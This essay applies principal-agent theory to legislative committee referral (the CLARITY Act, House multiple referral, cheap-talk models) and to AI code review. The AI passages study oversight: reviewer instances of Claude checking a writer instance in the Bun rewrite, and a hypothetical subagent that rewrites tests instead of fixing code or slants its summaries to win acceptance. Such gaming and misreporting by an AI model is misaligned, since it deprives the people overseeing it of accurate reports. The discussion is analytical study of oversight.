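# Overlapping reviewers as a check on delegates with divergent preferences

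## Delegation, divergent preferences and the idea of a second reviewer

In overlapping review, two or more parties examine the same piece of delegated work, and each reports directly to whoever ordered it. It is one answer to what economists and political scientists call the agency problem. Someone who delegates work to a person with more time or expertise gives up some control over the result, and the delegate may want a different result. Legislatures use overlapping review when they send one bill to several committees. Engineers do something similar when they have two AI models check what a third has written.

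The US House of Representatives handled H.R. 3633 this way in 2025. The bill concerns trade in cryptocurrencies and other digital assets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Crypto Legislation* (2025), it would give the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) the central role in regulating digital commodities and leave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) part of its authority over their first sale. Two House committees watch over those agencies: Agriculture over the CFTC, since futures markets grew up around farm goods, and Financial Services over the SEC. The title page of the reported bill, the U.S. Congress' *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025* (2025), shows a referral to both, in each case for the provisions within that committee's jurisdiction. Both approved the bill on June 10, Agriculture by 47 votes to 6 and Financial Services by 32 to 19, according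 to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Digital Asset CLARITY Act Heads to House Floor* (2025). On June 23 each committee reported an amendment that struck out everything after the opening formula and inserted a full substitute. The two chairmen had introduced the bill together, so the episode shows the form of overlapping review better than it shows one committee restraining another. (The House passed the bill that year. It failed to advance in the Senate on September 15, 2026, as Ullman and Wastler (2026), in *The CLARITY Act Stalls in the Senate*, relate.)

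The AI case comes from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated more than half a million lines of Bun from one programming language to another. (Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.) One instance of Claude wrote each piece, and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, not the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner separated the roles because "the Claude that wrote the code wants the code to get accepted." In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to a software library, then released it while the library was still using it. The code compiled, but a reviewer noticed the error.

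Anthropic counts nineteen regressions, or things that had stopped working, that surfaced after the new code went in. That may be a small number for a million lines, but without a comparison run that left out the reviewers, nobody can say how much they helped. The reviewers were also instances of Claude, like the writer, and may have shared its blind spots. Experiments on AI reviewers can measure this kind of overlap.

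In both cases, someone who could not check every line relied on others to do it and got two examinations of the same text. Each examiner could report directly to that person.

### Who is who

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Who Controls?*, define a principal as a player with the authority to take certain actions, and an agent as a player to whom the principal has given some of that authority. "Agent" now also means an AI program that acts on its own, so *delegate* is a safer word for whoever does the work and may prefer a different outcome. The *principal* is the party whose intent should govern that outcome: the full House, Sumner, or a coordinating AI that acts for a person. A *subagent* is an AI agent to which another agent or a person gives part of a task. A *reviewer* examines a delegate's output, or the same question the delegate worked on, and reports to the principal. A reviewer's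 *mandate* is the matters it may examine and the standard it applies. One party can fill two of these roles. The Agriculture Committee was a delegate when it drafted its substitute, and a reviewer to the extent that its draft helped the House judge the other committee's.

Delegation can go perfectly well. Lupia and McCubbins give two conditions, either of which protects the principal from ending up worse off than under the existing policy:

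- The principal knows enough to tell whether a proposal is better for her than the existing policy.
- The proposal that suits the delegate best is also the one with the best consequences for the principal.

If the principal knows enough to judge a proposal and the delegate shares her preferences, she gets her ideal policy. If she can judge the proposal but their preferences differ, she can reject anything worse than what she already has. If they share preferences but she can't judge the proposal, the worst that can happen is that she rejects a good one out of ignorance. If neither condition holds, she may accept something that leaves her worse off than if she had never delegated. A reviewer adds to what the principal knows but doesn't change the delegate's preferences.

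### Ideal points on a line from 0 to 100

Suppose outcomes lie on a line from 0 to 100. For a crypto bill, 0 might mean no rules on exchanges and 100 an outright ban. For a code change, 0 might mean shipping it untested and 100 testing it without end. A party's *ideal point* is the outcome it likes best. The principal's is 50, and three committees have ideal points at 20, 35 and 75. A committee's *bias*, b, is its ideal point minus the principal's, so the committee at 20 has a bias of −30. That committee is a *preference outlier*, meaning its ideal point is far from that of the body it serves.

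Treating a legislature as if it had a single ideal point requires an assumption, because its hundreds of members each have their own. If policies lie on a single line, the median member's ideal point can represent the chamber's, because it beats any other in a majority vote as long as all members prefer outcomes nearer to their own ideal points. With two or more dimensions, there is usually no point that beats all others, and majority votes can cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

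An AI model's ideal point can mean the output the model tends to produce when nothing constrains it, without implying that the model has desires. Sumner's remark about wanting can be read this way.

How much does a miss hurt? Formal models of delegation commonly use squared loss: the principal's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome x and her ideal point, or (x − 50)². If the committee at 35 gets exactly what it wants, the loss is (35 − 50)² = 225. The same sum for the others gives:

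| Committee's ideal point | Bias b | Principal's loss if the committee gets its way |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −30 | 900 |
| 35 | −15 | 225 |
| 75 | +25 | 625 |

The committee at 20 is twice as far from the principal as the committee at 35, so squaring the distance gives her four times the loss. Squaring also makes her dislike gambles. A coin toss between 20 and 50 averages 35, but its expected loss is 450, double that of a certain 35. Lupia and McCubbins use plain distance instead, which gives the toss and the certain 35 the same expected loss of 15. The principal ranks outcomes that are certain the same way under both measures, but a result that depends on her dislike of risk may hold under one and fail under the other.

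Squared loss helps to distinguish a delegate that makes mistakes from one that wants something else. A careless delegate with no bias, who aims at 50 but lands on 35 or 65 with equal chance, produces a loss of 225 every time, the same as the committee at 35. If the principal orders the work twice and averages the results, two careless delegates whose mistakes are independent will average 50 half the time and 35 or 65 the other half, so the expected loss drops to 112.5. Two delegates who both want 35 will average 35, and the loss stays at 225. In general, a single delegate's expected loss is b² + σ², where b is the delegate's bias and σ² is the variance of its errors, and averaging repeated work reduces only the second term.

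Skill works the same way, since a more capable delegate with an ideal point of 35 hits 35 more reliably. A delegate that has made a mistake may welcome correction, but one that prefers 35 has a reason to disguise 35 as 50. The memory bug in Bun was clearly a mistake. A reviewer that is good at finding mistakes may or may not be good at resisting a writer's bias toward getting its code accepted.

### Four ways to control a delegate

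In *The Logic of Delegation*, Kiewiet and McCubbins (1991) disputed the view that a Congress that delegates must eventually abdicate. They argued that how well Congress delegates matters more than how much. Their classification of four means of control is still the usual starting point. Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the book, places two of the four means before delegation and two after it.

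1. Contract design comes before. The principal settles in advance what the delegate will receive and for what, so that serving her pays. For an AI subagent, its instructions and the rewards used in its training do a similar job.
2. Screening and selection also come before. The principal picks a delegate whose ideal point is already close to 50. Parties in Congress do this when they draw their leaders from the middle of the party, though Lupia and McCubbins warn that effective screening is often hard.
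3. Monitoring and reporting requirements come after. The principal demands reports, audits at random, or waits for those whom the delegate has harmed to complain. All this costs money and time, and delegates can manipulate what they report.
4. Institutional checks, also after, give some other party the authority to stand in the delegate's way, as one chamber of a legislature can with another.

Overlapping review can fall under either of the last two means, monitoring or institutional checks. It is monitoring if the reviewer may only report its findings to the principal, with the advantage that the report does not come from the delegate. It is an institutional check if the reviewer may hold the work back. The first two means also apply, because somebody has to choose the reviewers and write their mandates.

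A worked example from Lupia and McCubbins shows how a second source can make a reporting requirement effective. An informant receives $19 if the principal accepts proposal X, $24 if she accepts proposal Y, and $11 if she rejects the proposal. Either proposal would leave the principal worse off, and a lie costs the informant $10. Persuading her to accept X then nets $9, which is less than $11, so the informant tells the truth. Persuading her to accept Y nets $14, so the informant lies. These figures assume that the lie is always exposed. In the formal model in their appendix, the informant pays the penalty only if a verifier exposes the lie, which happens with probability v. With the same numbers, the informant gains by lying about X whenever 19 − 10v is more than 11, which means whenever the chance of exposure is below 80 percent. A competent second reviewer raises v and so can deter the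 lie about X, but even a perfect reviewer cannot deter the lie about Y, because that lie gains the informant $13 and the penalty is only $10.

A reviewer is also a delegate, and Lupia and McCubbins acknowledge that relying on a third party for information is itself an agency problem. According to the Wikisum notes, critics made a similar complaint about Congress, accusing it of making matters worse when it set up the General Accounting Office to oversee executive spending that the Treasury already audited. Lupia and McCubbins respond by restricting who can serve as the second source. It must know the subject and have an incentive to reveal what it knows. It must also either stand to lose something by acting or by lying, or have preferences that the principal knows to be in direct conflict with the first source's. By that test, the committee at 75 is a more promising check on the committee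 at 20 than the committee at 35 is, even though 35 is closer to the principal.

They then compare countries. US legislators have the most potential verifiers, since two chambers, a separately elected president and committees such as Appropriations and Budget all have occasion to contradict one another. British backbenchers have the fewest, and Japanese backbenchers have slightly more. The comparison is based on constitutional structure and does not measure how often legislators caught a misleading proposal. But it highlights that the principal must also be free to act on what she learns. A British backbencher who discovers that a minister's bill is bad still depends on the party leadership for endorsement at the next election.

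### Arrangements that look similar

Under a division of labour, each party handles a different part of the job and no part gets a second review. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Isotopes AI, gives an example from financial analysis. One subagent assumes that the fiscal year ends in December, another assumes that it ends in March, and neither can see the other's work. The parent agent receives conflicting figures but cannot see the assumptions behind them. The paper's own design adds critics that examine the producer's output. H.R. 3633 falls between division of labour and overlapping review. Read strictly, the referral limited each committee to the provisions within its jurisdiction, but each committee reported a substitute for the whole text.

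In a chain of command, the second party to look at the work stands between the delegate and the principal. Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* analyses parliamentary government as a set of delegation relationships. In their simplest form, these make a single chain in which voters choose legislators, legislators support a cabinet, and ministers direct civil servants. Information comes back up the same chain. If the committee at 20 had to send its draft through the committee at 35, the floor would learn only what the committee at 35 chose to pass on, and both committees would like an outcome below 50. Equal reporting rights remove this filter by letting each reviewer report its finding directly to the principal on the same terms.

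A spare is a second party that stays idle until the first one fails, like a backup generator. It protects against breakdowns that somebody can see. The committee at 20 delivers a competent draft on time, at 20, so there is no breakdown to activate the spare.

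## How far one unrepresentative delegate can move the outcome

A committee at 20 that drafts alone can pull the result away from a principal at 50 if it controls which proposals she considers or knows facts that she lacks. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast 1987) lists both advantages among the traditional foundations of committee power in the US Congress, together with gatekeeping, the power to keep a matter from reaching the floor.

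### Control of the proposal

Suppose that the status quo is at 70 and that the principal can only accept the committee's proposal or keep the status quo. Legislatures call this a closed rule; under an open rule, she could choose any policy. The status quo is 20 away from her ideal point of 50, so she will accept any proposal from 30 to 70. The committee proposes 30, the acceptable point nearest to its own ideal point of 20. The committee gets all the gain from the change, since its loss falls from 2,500 to 100 while hers stays at (30 − 50)² = 400.

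Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out this model for local public spending. An "agenda setter", such as a school superintendent, wants the largest budget that voters will pass. The voters choose between his figure and a fallback fixed by law. The worse the fallback, the more he can extract. The committee at 20 benefits from a bad status quo in the same way:

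| Status quo | What the principal accepts | What the committee at 20 obtains | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 to 55 | 45 | 25 |
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 30 | 400 |
| 80 | 20 to 80 | 20 | 900 |
| 95 | 5 to 95 | 20 | 900 |

Voters may be better off if the superintendent can raise some tax without asking them. When the fallback is no budget at all, a "no" vote closes the schools, so voters will pass a budget well above the one they like best. A modest guaranteed budget weakens that threat. Romer and Rosenthal saw a possible test of this in Oregon, where school districts could levy a certain amount without a vote. The formula started from a base tied to each district's 1916 spending and added 6 percent a year, so the fallback varied widely between districts for reasons unrelated to current budgets.

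The model assumes that there is a single vote, that the setter knows exactly what the voters will accept, and that nobody else can make a proposal. Rosenthal (2012) himself says in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. If the principal can amend the proposal, she changes it from 30 to 50 and the committee loses its advantage.

The House floor can bypass a committee. A petition with 218 signatures can take a bill away from it, and the Speaker can create a special committee for the purpose. Shepsle and Weingast argue that these devices rarely succeed because committees get another chance at a bill in conference, where the two chambers reconcile their versions, and can block or alter it there. The effect of a late veto depends on the status quo. With the status quo at 70, the committee at 20 would accept an amendment to 50 rather than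 kill the bill. With the status quo at 35, it would kill the bill, leaving the floor with 35.

### Private information

Even a principal who can amend freely has to know which policy will produce the outcome she wants. Let 50 stand for a moderately well-protected crypto market. The strictness needed to get there, θ, depends on how common fraud is. Suppose each extra point of strictness raises the outcome by one point. A committee that has held hearings knows θ, but the principal knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If she has to guess, she sets the rules at 50, and her expected loss is 100²/12, or about 833.

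Now suppose she asks a committee whose ideal outcome is 40 and which would like the rules set at θ − 10. If she believed its figure, it would report one 10 too low. She knows its bias, so she would add 10 back, but then the committee would do better to report a figure 20 too low. This repeats without end, so she can't believe any exact figure it reports.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how much information survives. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the informed party divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because messages cost nothing and bind nobody. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect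 statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

For the committee at 40, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, split at 70. If the committee reports "below 70", the principal sets the rules at 35, the middle of that interval. If it reports "above 70", she sets them at 85. The committee has no reason to lie. When θ is 75 it wants 65, which is closer to 85 than to 35, and when θ is 65 it wants 55, which is closer to 35. An even split at 50 would fail because the committee would sometimes lie. The principal's responses would be 25 and 75, and with θ at 55 the committee would want 45, which is closer to 25, so it would claim that θ was below 50.

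Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues (2013), in *Legislative Committees as Information Intermediaries*, give the principal's expected loss in this standard case, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

L = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

Here b is the size of the bias and N is the number of intervals. N equals (√(1 + 2/b) − 1)/2, rounded up to a whole number. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if the intervals were equal, and the second is the uncertainty added by their unequal lengths. Multiplying by 10,000 converts the result to the scale from 0 to 100. A bias of 10 means b = 0.1 and N = 2, so the loss is 1/48 + 0.01, or about 308 after conversion. With a bias of 20 there are still two intervals, but the split moves to 90 and the loss rises to about 608. When the bias is 25 or more, N is 1 and the committee's report contains no information.

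| Size of bias | Intervals | Loss if she asks for advice | Loss if she hands over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 159 | 25 |
| 10 | 2 | 308 | 100 |
| 15 (committee at 35) | 2 | 433 | 225 |
| 20 | 2 | 608 | 400 |
| 25 (committee at 75) | 1 | 833 | 625 |
| 30 (committee at 20) | 1 | 833 | 900 |

A principal who knows the delegate's bias and allows for it still gets 50 on average, but the bias makes the outcome less accurate. This hurts the delegate too. The committee, whose ideal is 40, has an expected loss of about 408, which is the principal's expected loss of 308 plus another 100 because the average outcome is 10 away from the committee's ideal.

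The last column shows her loss if she lets the committee choose the policy itself. The committee uses everything it knows but always misses her ideal by its bias, b, so her loss is b². That is better than asking for advice until the bias reaches about 29. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds more generally that a principal does better to hand over control than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves her worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

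This helps to explain why a legislature would limit its own power to amend bills. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, start from Richard Fenno's observation, in his study of the House Appropriations Committee, that a subcommittee chairman's reputation for expertise is a strategic asset on the floor. Members who suspect that a chairman is using his expertise strategically will rewrite his bill, but if they always do, the committee has little reason to study the subject. In their model, a closed rule, which bars floor amendments, gives the committee a reason to learn and to use what it learns. The floor accepts some bias in return, and it gains overall unless preferences are very far apart or expertise is very hard to acquire. Letting the committee make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which seemed only to hurt a principal who knew all the facts,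 can therefore help one who doesn't.

### Are committees preference outliers?

How far an unrepresentative delegate can move the outcome depends on how large the delegate's bias is in practice. Many studies of Congress had portrayed committees as groups of "high demanders", such as farm-state members who seek seats on Agriculture. In *Are Congressional Committees Composed of Preference Outliers?*, Krehbiel (1990) tested this view using interest groups' ratings of members of four Congresses, from 1979 to 1987. With a few exceptions, he could not confidently reject the hypothesis that a committee and its chamber had identical preferences. This does not show that their preferences were identical, because a committee has only a few dozen members and a test on such a small sample can easily miss a moderate difference.

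Other scholars disagreed about how common outlier committees were. Weingast and Marshall reported in 1988 that many committees were strong outliers, a result that *The Committee Outlier Debate* attributes mostly to incorrectly executed methods. Ambrus and colleagues count a 1996 study by Dion and Huber among those that found many outliers, and a 1993 book by Cox and McCubbins among those that found no convincing evidence of them. They also describe Poole and Rosenthal's finding that the Democratic members of four House committees (Agriculture, Armed Services, Veterans' Affairs, and Education and Labor) became much less representative after the early 1950s. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in method. *The Effects of Measurement and Methods Decisions on Committee Preference Outlier Results* (2008) points out that the studies measured preferences differently and used different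 statistical methods.

*Outlying committees in the statehouse* (2000) compared committees with their chambers in the lower houses of 12 states, using roll-call votes, surveys and the characteristics of members' districts. It found few outliers, especially among the important control committees. *Jurisdiction, institutional structure, and committee representativeness* (2006) found that a committee's jurisdiction had little discernible effect on how representative it was, although committees that hand out benefits should be the least representative if members choose committees for the benefits they can bring home. Representativeness varied instead with the effective number of parties in the state and with how professional its legislature was. One possible reason is that competitive parties hold each other to committee seats in proportion to their strength in the chamber, which rules out many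 potential outliers.

Parties can also make committees less representative of their chambers. *Party Effects in State Legislative Committees* estimated from data on all state committees from 1996 to 2014 that winning the majority gives a party a bonus of eight and a half percentage points in committee seats and shifts committees substantially toward its ideology. Evidence from chambers that happened to be tied supported this finding. In the US House, *The Partisanship of House Committees and Member Self-Selection* found that members sit on committees whose partisanship matches the ideological extremity of their districts.

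Together, the studies suggest that the committee at 20 is an exception. But they mostly measure general preferences, while the models depend on the bias on the specific bill. A member with an average voting record can still be far from the median on cotton subsidies.

### Choosing a biased committee on purpose

Ambrus and colleagues show why replacing a biased committee with one at 50 can be a mistake. In their model, only a lobbyist starts out knowing the facts, and everybody knows the lobbyist's bias. The lobbyist talks to the committee, which then sends a bill to the floor. A committee at 50 would learn no more than the floor could have learned by asking the lobbyist directly.

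The best choice depends on how biased the lobbyist is:

- Up to a bias of about 17, the floor should use a closed rule and appoint a committee that shares the lobbyist's preferences exactly. The lobbyist then has nothing to hide from it. With a bias of 10, the floor's loss is 100, against 308 from asking directly.
- From about 17 to 32, a closed rule is still best, but with a committee somewhere between the floor and the lobbyist. If the lobbyist's bias is 30, a committee with a bias of 15 brings the loss to about 658, against 833 from asking directly.
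- From about 32 to 50, the floor should use an open rule and a committee biased *against* the lobbyist.
- Above 50, no committee can get any information out of the lobbyist.

The surprising case is a committee whose bias opposes the lobbyist's. Ambrus and colleagues give an example in which the lobbyist's bias is +30 and the committee's is about −13. (A closed rule would do slightly better when the lobbyist's bias is 30, but the mechanism is the same.) If θ is the money an agency needs, the lobbyist reports "low" when θ is below about 13 and "high" otherwise. The committee passes on every "low" report unchanged but changes about 13 percent of "high" reports to "low". The floor knows this, so it sets a budget of 30 when it hears "low" and about 57 when it hears "high".

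A lobbyist who knows that the need is 10 wants a budget of 40. Reporting "low" leads to a budget of 30, and reporting "high" leads to 57. Since 30 is closer to 40, the lobbyist admits that the need is low. If the committee had passed reports on faithfully, the floor would have responded to "low" with about 7, and the lobbyist would have said "high". The committee's distortion brings the result of an honest report closer to what the lobbyist wants, and the floor's expected loss falls from 833 to 700.

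This equilibrium looks fragile, because the committee has to be exactly indifferent between its two messages whenever it hears "high". Ambrus and colleagues reply that a little uncertainty about the committee's bias would produce nearly the same behaviour without requiring indifference. The equilibrium would also be hard to use in practice, because the floor would have to pick a committee for each lobbyist, whereas real committees sit for years and deal with many interests.

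Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation*, looked for the pattern in House bills from 2001 to 2011. They could not observe the lobbyists, so they used each bill's sponsor as a proxy. To approximate a free choice of committee, they examined bills that the House had referred to several committees (slightly more than three on average), one of which became the primary committee. The primary committee was very likely to be the one closest to the sponsor, unless the sponsor's bias was very large. Closed rules were almost universal for sponsors with little bias and almost absent for those with a great deal. Individual cases varied widely around these averages.

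The theory predicts both patterns, but so do other explanations. The model defines the floor's position as the median member's, but the paper measures it by the majority leader's, so an "unbiased" sponsor is one who votes like the majority leader. Party leaders who protect their allies' bills from amendment would therefore produce the same link between low bias and closed rules. A sponsor may also have a like-minded committee because legislators who specialise in a subject tend to lean the same way on it.

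### Divergence in an AI subagent

For an AI subagent, bias usually means that the criterion developers trained or scored it on differs, often only partly, from the intent behind the instruction. Suppose a person asks a subagent to fix how a program handles dates, and the subagent's training rewarded passing tests. In most cases the fix that passes the tests is also the one she wants. The two differ when a test is wrong, or when rewriting the test is easier than fixing the program.

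A subagent can influence the outcome in the same two ways as a committee, through what it proposes and what it alone has seen. It returns one finished change, and the alternative is a broken program, so the person who assigned the task has reason to accept a change that is well short of what she wanted. She can amend it, but only if she reads the code. The subagent has also read files and run commands whose results she sees only in its summary. In the cheap-talk model, a sender chooses its words to steer the reader. Training that rewarded summaries for being accepted could slant them the same way, even if the subagent made no such calculation.

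The model's assumption that the principal knows b fits less well. A legislator can look up a committee's voting record, but a person who has just started a subagent may have no idea how far its training criterion is from her intent. If she accepts its report as given, she in effect hands over the decision, and her loss is b². Accepting the report is a good choice at a bias of 10, where she loses 100 instead of the 308 she would lose by discounting it, but a poor one at 50, where she loses 2,500.

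Partial divergence also makes the bias hard to estimate. A subagent that is always 3 points off has the same expected squared-error loss, 9, as one that is exactly right in 99 tasks out of 100 and 30 points off in the other. A reviewer who checks ten tasks from each will see the same small error in all ten of the first subagent's tasks, but has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing wrong in the second's.

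## Overlapping referral: letting more than one committee take up the same matter

The committee at 20 can block a policy change only while no other committee may send the floor a bill on the same subject. A legislature can end this monopoly by also referring bills to a second committee. Depending on the rules, the second committee either gives a bill another way to reach the floor or adds another obstacle.

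Legislatures share bills between committees in three ways:

- In a joint referral, several committees receive the whole bill at the same time.
- In a sequential referral, a further committee receives the bill after the first one has reported.
- In a split referral, each committee receives a different part.

Only joint and sequential referral let two committees examine the same text. A split referral gives each committee a different part, so if a committee at 20 receives the one part it cares about, no other committee examines that part.

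### Referral in the US House

Until 1975, House precedents prohibited sending a bill to more than one committee (Oleszek 2007, *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes*). The idea of changing this came from a select committee that Richard Bolling of Missouri chaired in 1973 and 1974. The House authorised joint, sequential and split referral in the Committee Reform Amendments of 1974, which took effect in January 1975. Joint referral soon dominated, accounting for more than 94 percent of multiple referrals in the Congress of 1985–86 (King 1994, *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions*).

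Speaker Tip O'Neill announced in 1983 that he would name a "primary" committee whenever he referred a bill to more than one. In 1995 the new Republican majority made this compulsory and abolished joint referral. The House restored joint referral in 2003, but only for extraordinary circumstances. By 2020 Speakers had apparently used this exception three times, always for legislation on Medicare's prescription drug benefit.

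The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* (2020) describes the current referral system. The Speaker formally refers each bill, but the nonpartisan House Parliamentarian makes the decision in practice. The primary committee is the one with jurisdiction over the bill's main subject. Additional committees receive the whole text at the same time, but may act only on the provisions within their jurisdictions. If one of them recommends changes outside its jurisdiction, a member can object on the floor. Once the primary committee has reported the bill, the Speaker usually sets a deadline for the additional committees, and any that misses the deadline automatically loses the bill. Speakers rarely set a deadline for the primary committee.

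### Either may release, or both must clear

Suppose the floor amends any bill that reaches it to match its own ideal point, 50. A committee that holds a bill then chooses between 50 and the status quo, and it blocks the bill if it prefers the status quo.

The committee at 20 is 30 points from 50. Every status quo from 0 up to 50 is closer to it than that, so it blocks change to all of them. The committee at 75 is 25 points from 50 and blocks change to every status quo above 50, except at exactly 100, where it is indifferent. In general, a committee with bias b blocks change to any status quo between 50 and 50 + 2b.

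If both committees receive the bill and either may release it, the floor can change any status quo, because there is none that both committees want to keep. The committee at 75 will release a bill to change a status quo of 30, and the committee at 20 will release one to change a status quo of 70. If both committees must clear the bill, either can block it, so every status quo except 50 survives. The committees' preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the release rule.

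A committee at 35 is a less useful partner for the committee at 20. Both committees block changes to status quos between 20 and 50, so these stay in place even if either committee may release a bill. Only status quos below 20 become open to change. For example, the committee at 35 prefers 50, which is 15 points from its ideal, to a status quo of 10, which is 25 points away.

The table adds the principal's average loss, using squared distance, if the status quo is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100.

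| Committees | Rule | Status quos that stay blocked | Principal's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 alone | | 0 to 50 | 417 |
| 20 and 75 | Either may release | None | 0 |
| 20 and 75 | Both must clear | All except 50 | 833 |
| 20 and 35 | Either may release | 20 to 50 | 90 |
| 20 and 35 | Both must clear | 0 to 50 | 417 |

A second committee can help a good deal even if it is biased in the same direction as the first. Adding the committee at 35 leaves 30 of the 50 points blocked but removes almost four fifths of the loss, because the status quos it opens to change are the ones furthest from 50. If both committees must approve a change, adding the second makes no difference, since the committee at 20 already blocks everything the committee at 35 would block.

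The example assumes that the floor can amend freely and knows where 50 is. If the floor cannot amend a committee's proposal, the outcome also depends on who may propose. The example also assumes that committees care only about policy, though real committees also care about their jurisdiction.

The House's present system falls between the two rules. A primary committee can usually block a bill by refusing to report it, whatever the additional committees think, while an additional committee can only delay the bill until the Speaker's deadline. So if the committee at 20 is primary, it normally keeps its power to block even when the committee at 75 is added. If the committee at 75 is primary, the committee at 20 can delay a bill but cannot block it unless the Speaker lets it.

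How much an additional committee can block is open to dispute. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) gives the example of the 2009 bill to cap carbon emissions and let firms trade permits. The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote most of it, but the original version included tax preferences, which are under the jurisdiction of the Ways and Means Committee. In Doran's account, both committees had to clear the bill, because Energy and Commerce could not take it to the floor until Ways and Means had approved or rejected the tax provisions. The Speaker's power to set a deadline for a committee makes this veto weaker than Doran suggests, though a Speaker may not want to use that power against a powerful committee.

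Political scientists who modelled the earlier rules also doubted that multiple referral would help bills reach the floor. Young (1996), in *Committee Gatekeeping and Proposal Power under Single and Multiple Referral*, found support for the hypothesis that multiple referral increases obstruction. Bawn (1996), in *Strategic Responses to Institutional Change*, argued that multiple referral seems to remove committees' power to keep bills from the floor, but that a motivated committee can still dominate the late stages of the process.

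Another limit, King points out, is that committees may share a bill without sharing a jurisdiction. Even under joint referral, each committee in practice worked only on the issues already within its domain, because going further invited a challenge in the Rules Committee or on the floor. When two committees divide a bill this way, each reviews only part of it. The committee at 75 can restrain the committee at 20 only if both can act on the same provision.

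### What happens to shared bills

*Multiple Referral and U.S. House Legislative Success in the 1990s* (Krutz and Cullison, 2008) draws its evidence from 2,649 House bills introduced between 1991 and 1998. The bills dealt with agriculture, the environment, education, health care and telecommunications. About a third went to more than one committee. Most of those went to two, but five bills went to nine.

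Shared bills were more likely than bills sent to one committee to get a hearing (16.5 percent versus 13.3 percent), but less likely to get out of committee (about 8 percent versus 10 percent) or become law (1.8 percent versus 3.6 percent).

The extra hearings make sense, because any one committee can hold a hearing without the others' consent. But the gain is small. If each committee independently had a 13.3 percent chance of taking up a bill, two committees would give it a chance of about 25 percent. The actual chance may be lower than that partly because, according to earlier research cited by Krutz and Cullison, one committee usually takes the lead on a shared bill with broad support, and the others wait until they are sure that it intends to act.

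From 1991 to 1994, under joint referral, a shared bill that had received a hearing was 26 percentage points less likely to be reported than a bill with one committee. From 1995 to 1998, with a primary committee in charge, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Krutz and Cullison credit the primary committee with more cooperation, or at least less conflict. But party control of the House changed at the same time as the rule, and the data are not enough to separate the effects of the two.

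A requirement that both committees clear a bill can't fully explain the earlier figure, because Krutz and Cullison counted a bill as reported as soon as one committee reported it. Committees may have dropped bills that they expected another committee to stop. The shared bills may also have been harder to begin with, because bills that touch several jurisdictions tend to be complicated. The analysis controlled for the sponsor's party and seniority and for the number and party mix of the cosponsors, but not for complexity.

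Shared bills also did worse on the floor, both before and after 1995. In the regressions, a bill reported by a committee was about 33 percentage points less likely to pass if it was shared. Elsewhere the article describes the difference as 60 percent and as four to one, so the direction is more certain than the size. Among bills that passed the House, shared bills became law about as often as the others.

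None of this shows whether the floor wanted the bills that failed. A lower passage rate hurts the principal if a committee at 20 blocked a move to 50, but helps if the second committee exposed a bad bill.

### How a subject escapes one committee

A committee can break a rival's monopoly on a subject by sharing the rival's bill or by winning a bill of its own on the same subject. King distinguishes "statutory" jurisdiction, which the House writes into its rules, from "common law" jurisdiction, which builds up through precedent. When a bill doesn't clearly belong to one committee, the Parliamentarian has 24 hours to refer it. He looks for the committee whose existing work is closest, and his decision governs later bills on the same subject.

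King studied 2,534 hearings the House Commerce Committee held between 1947 and 1990. Just after a reorganisation in 1946, more than 90 percent of its hearing activity on bills concerned subjects listed in the rules. By 1974, more than a third concerned unlisted subjects. Over the whole period, the committee gained 133 new issues through referrals, about three a year. Of these, 110 came up in connection with a bill on a subject the committee already controlled.

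A House committee on commerce came to handle health through its work on shipping, which brought it bills on quarantine at seaports. Steamboat boiler explosions killed 1,155 people on the western rivers between 1848 and 1852, and the federal government opened marine hospitals along the busy rivers. When yellow fever and cholera spread later in the century, those hospitals were part of the only federal health organisation able to help. By 1900 the committee had broad jurisdiction over health, although the House did not write this into its rules until 1946.

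The Commerce Committee is an extreme case. King chose it because people in Congress considered it the most expansionist House committee, and he wanted the hardest test for the view that jurisdictions never change. A committee with a narrow subject has fewer related issues to claim.

Committees rarely take settled subjects from one another. King says that almost all jurisdictional change happens in new areas, or in old ones that events have made people see differently, and cites *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, a 1993 article by Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert. An outlier committee that controls cotton subsidies therefore has less to fear from rivals than one that hopes to control digital assets. But competition for a new subject may not last, since the first referral can create another monopoly. A former committee staff director told King, "If you lose with the parliamentarians,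 you've lost forever."

### The threat of a rival bill

A committee may hold back because it fears losing jurisdiction over a subject, even if no rival bill ever appears. De Figueiredo (2011) models this idea in *Committee Jurisdiction, Congressional Behavior and Policy Outcomes*. In the model, legislators care about how close policy is to what they want, how much jurisdiction their committee has, and how much work a bill takes. A committee can gain jurisdiction only if another loses it.

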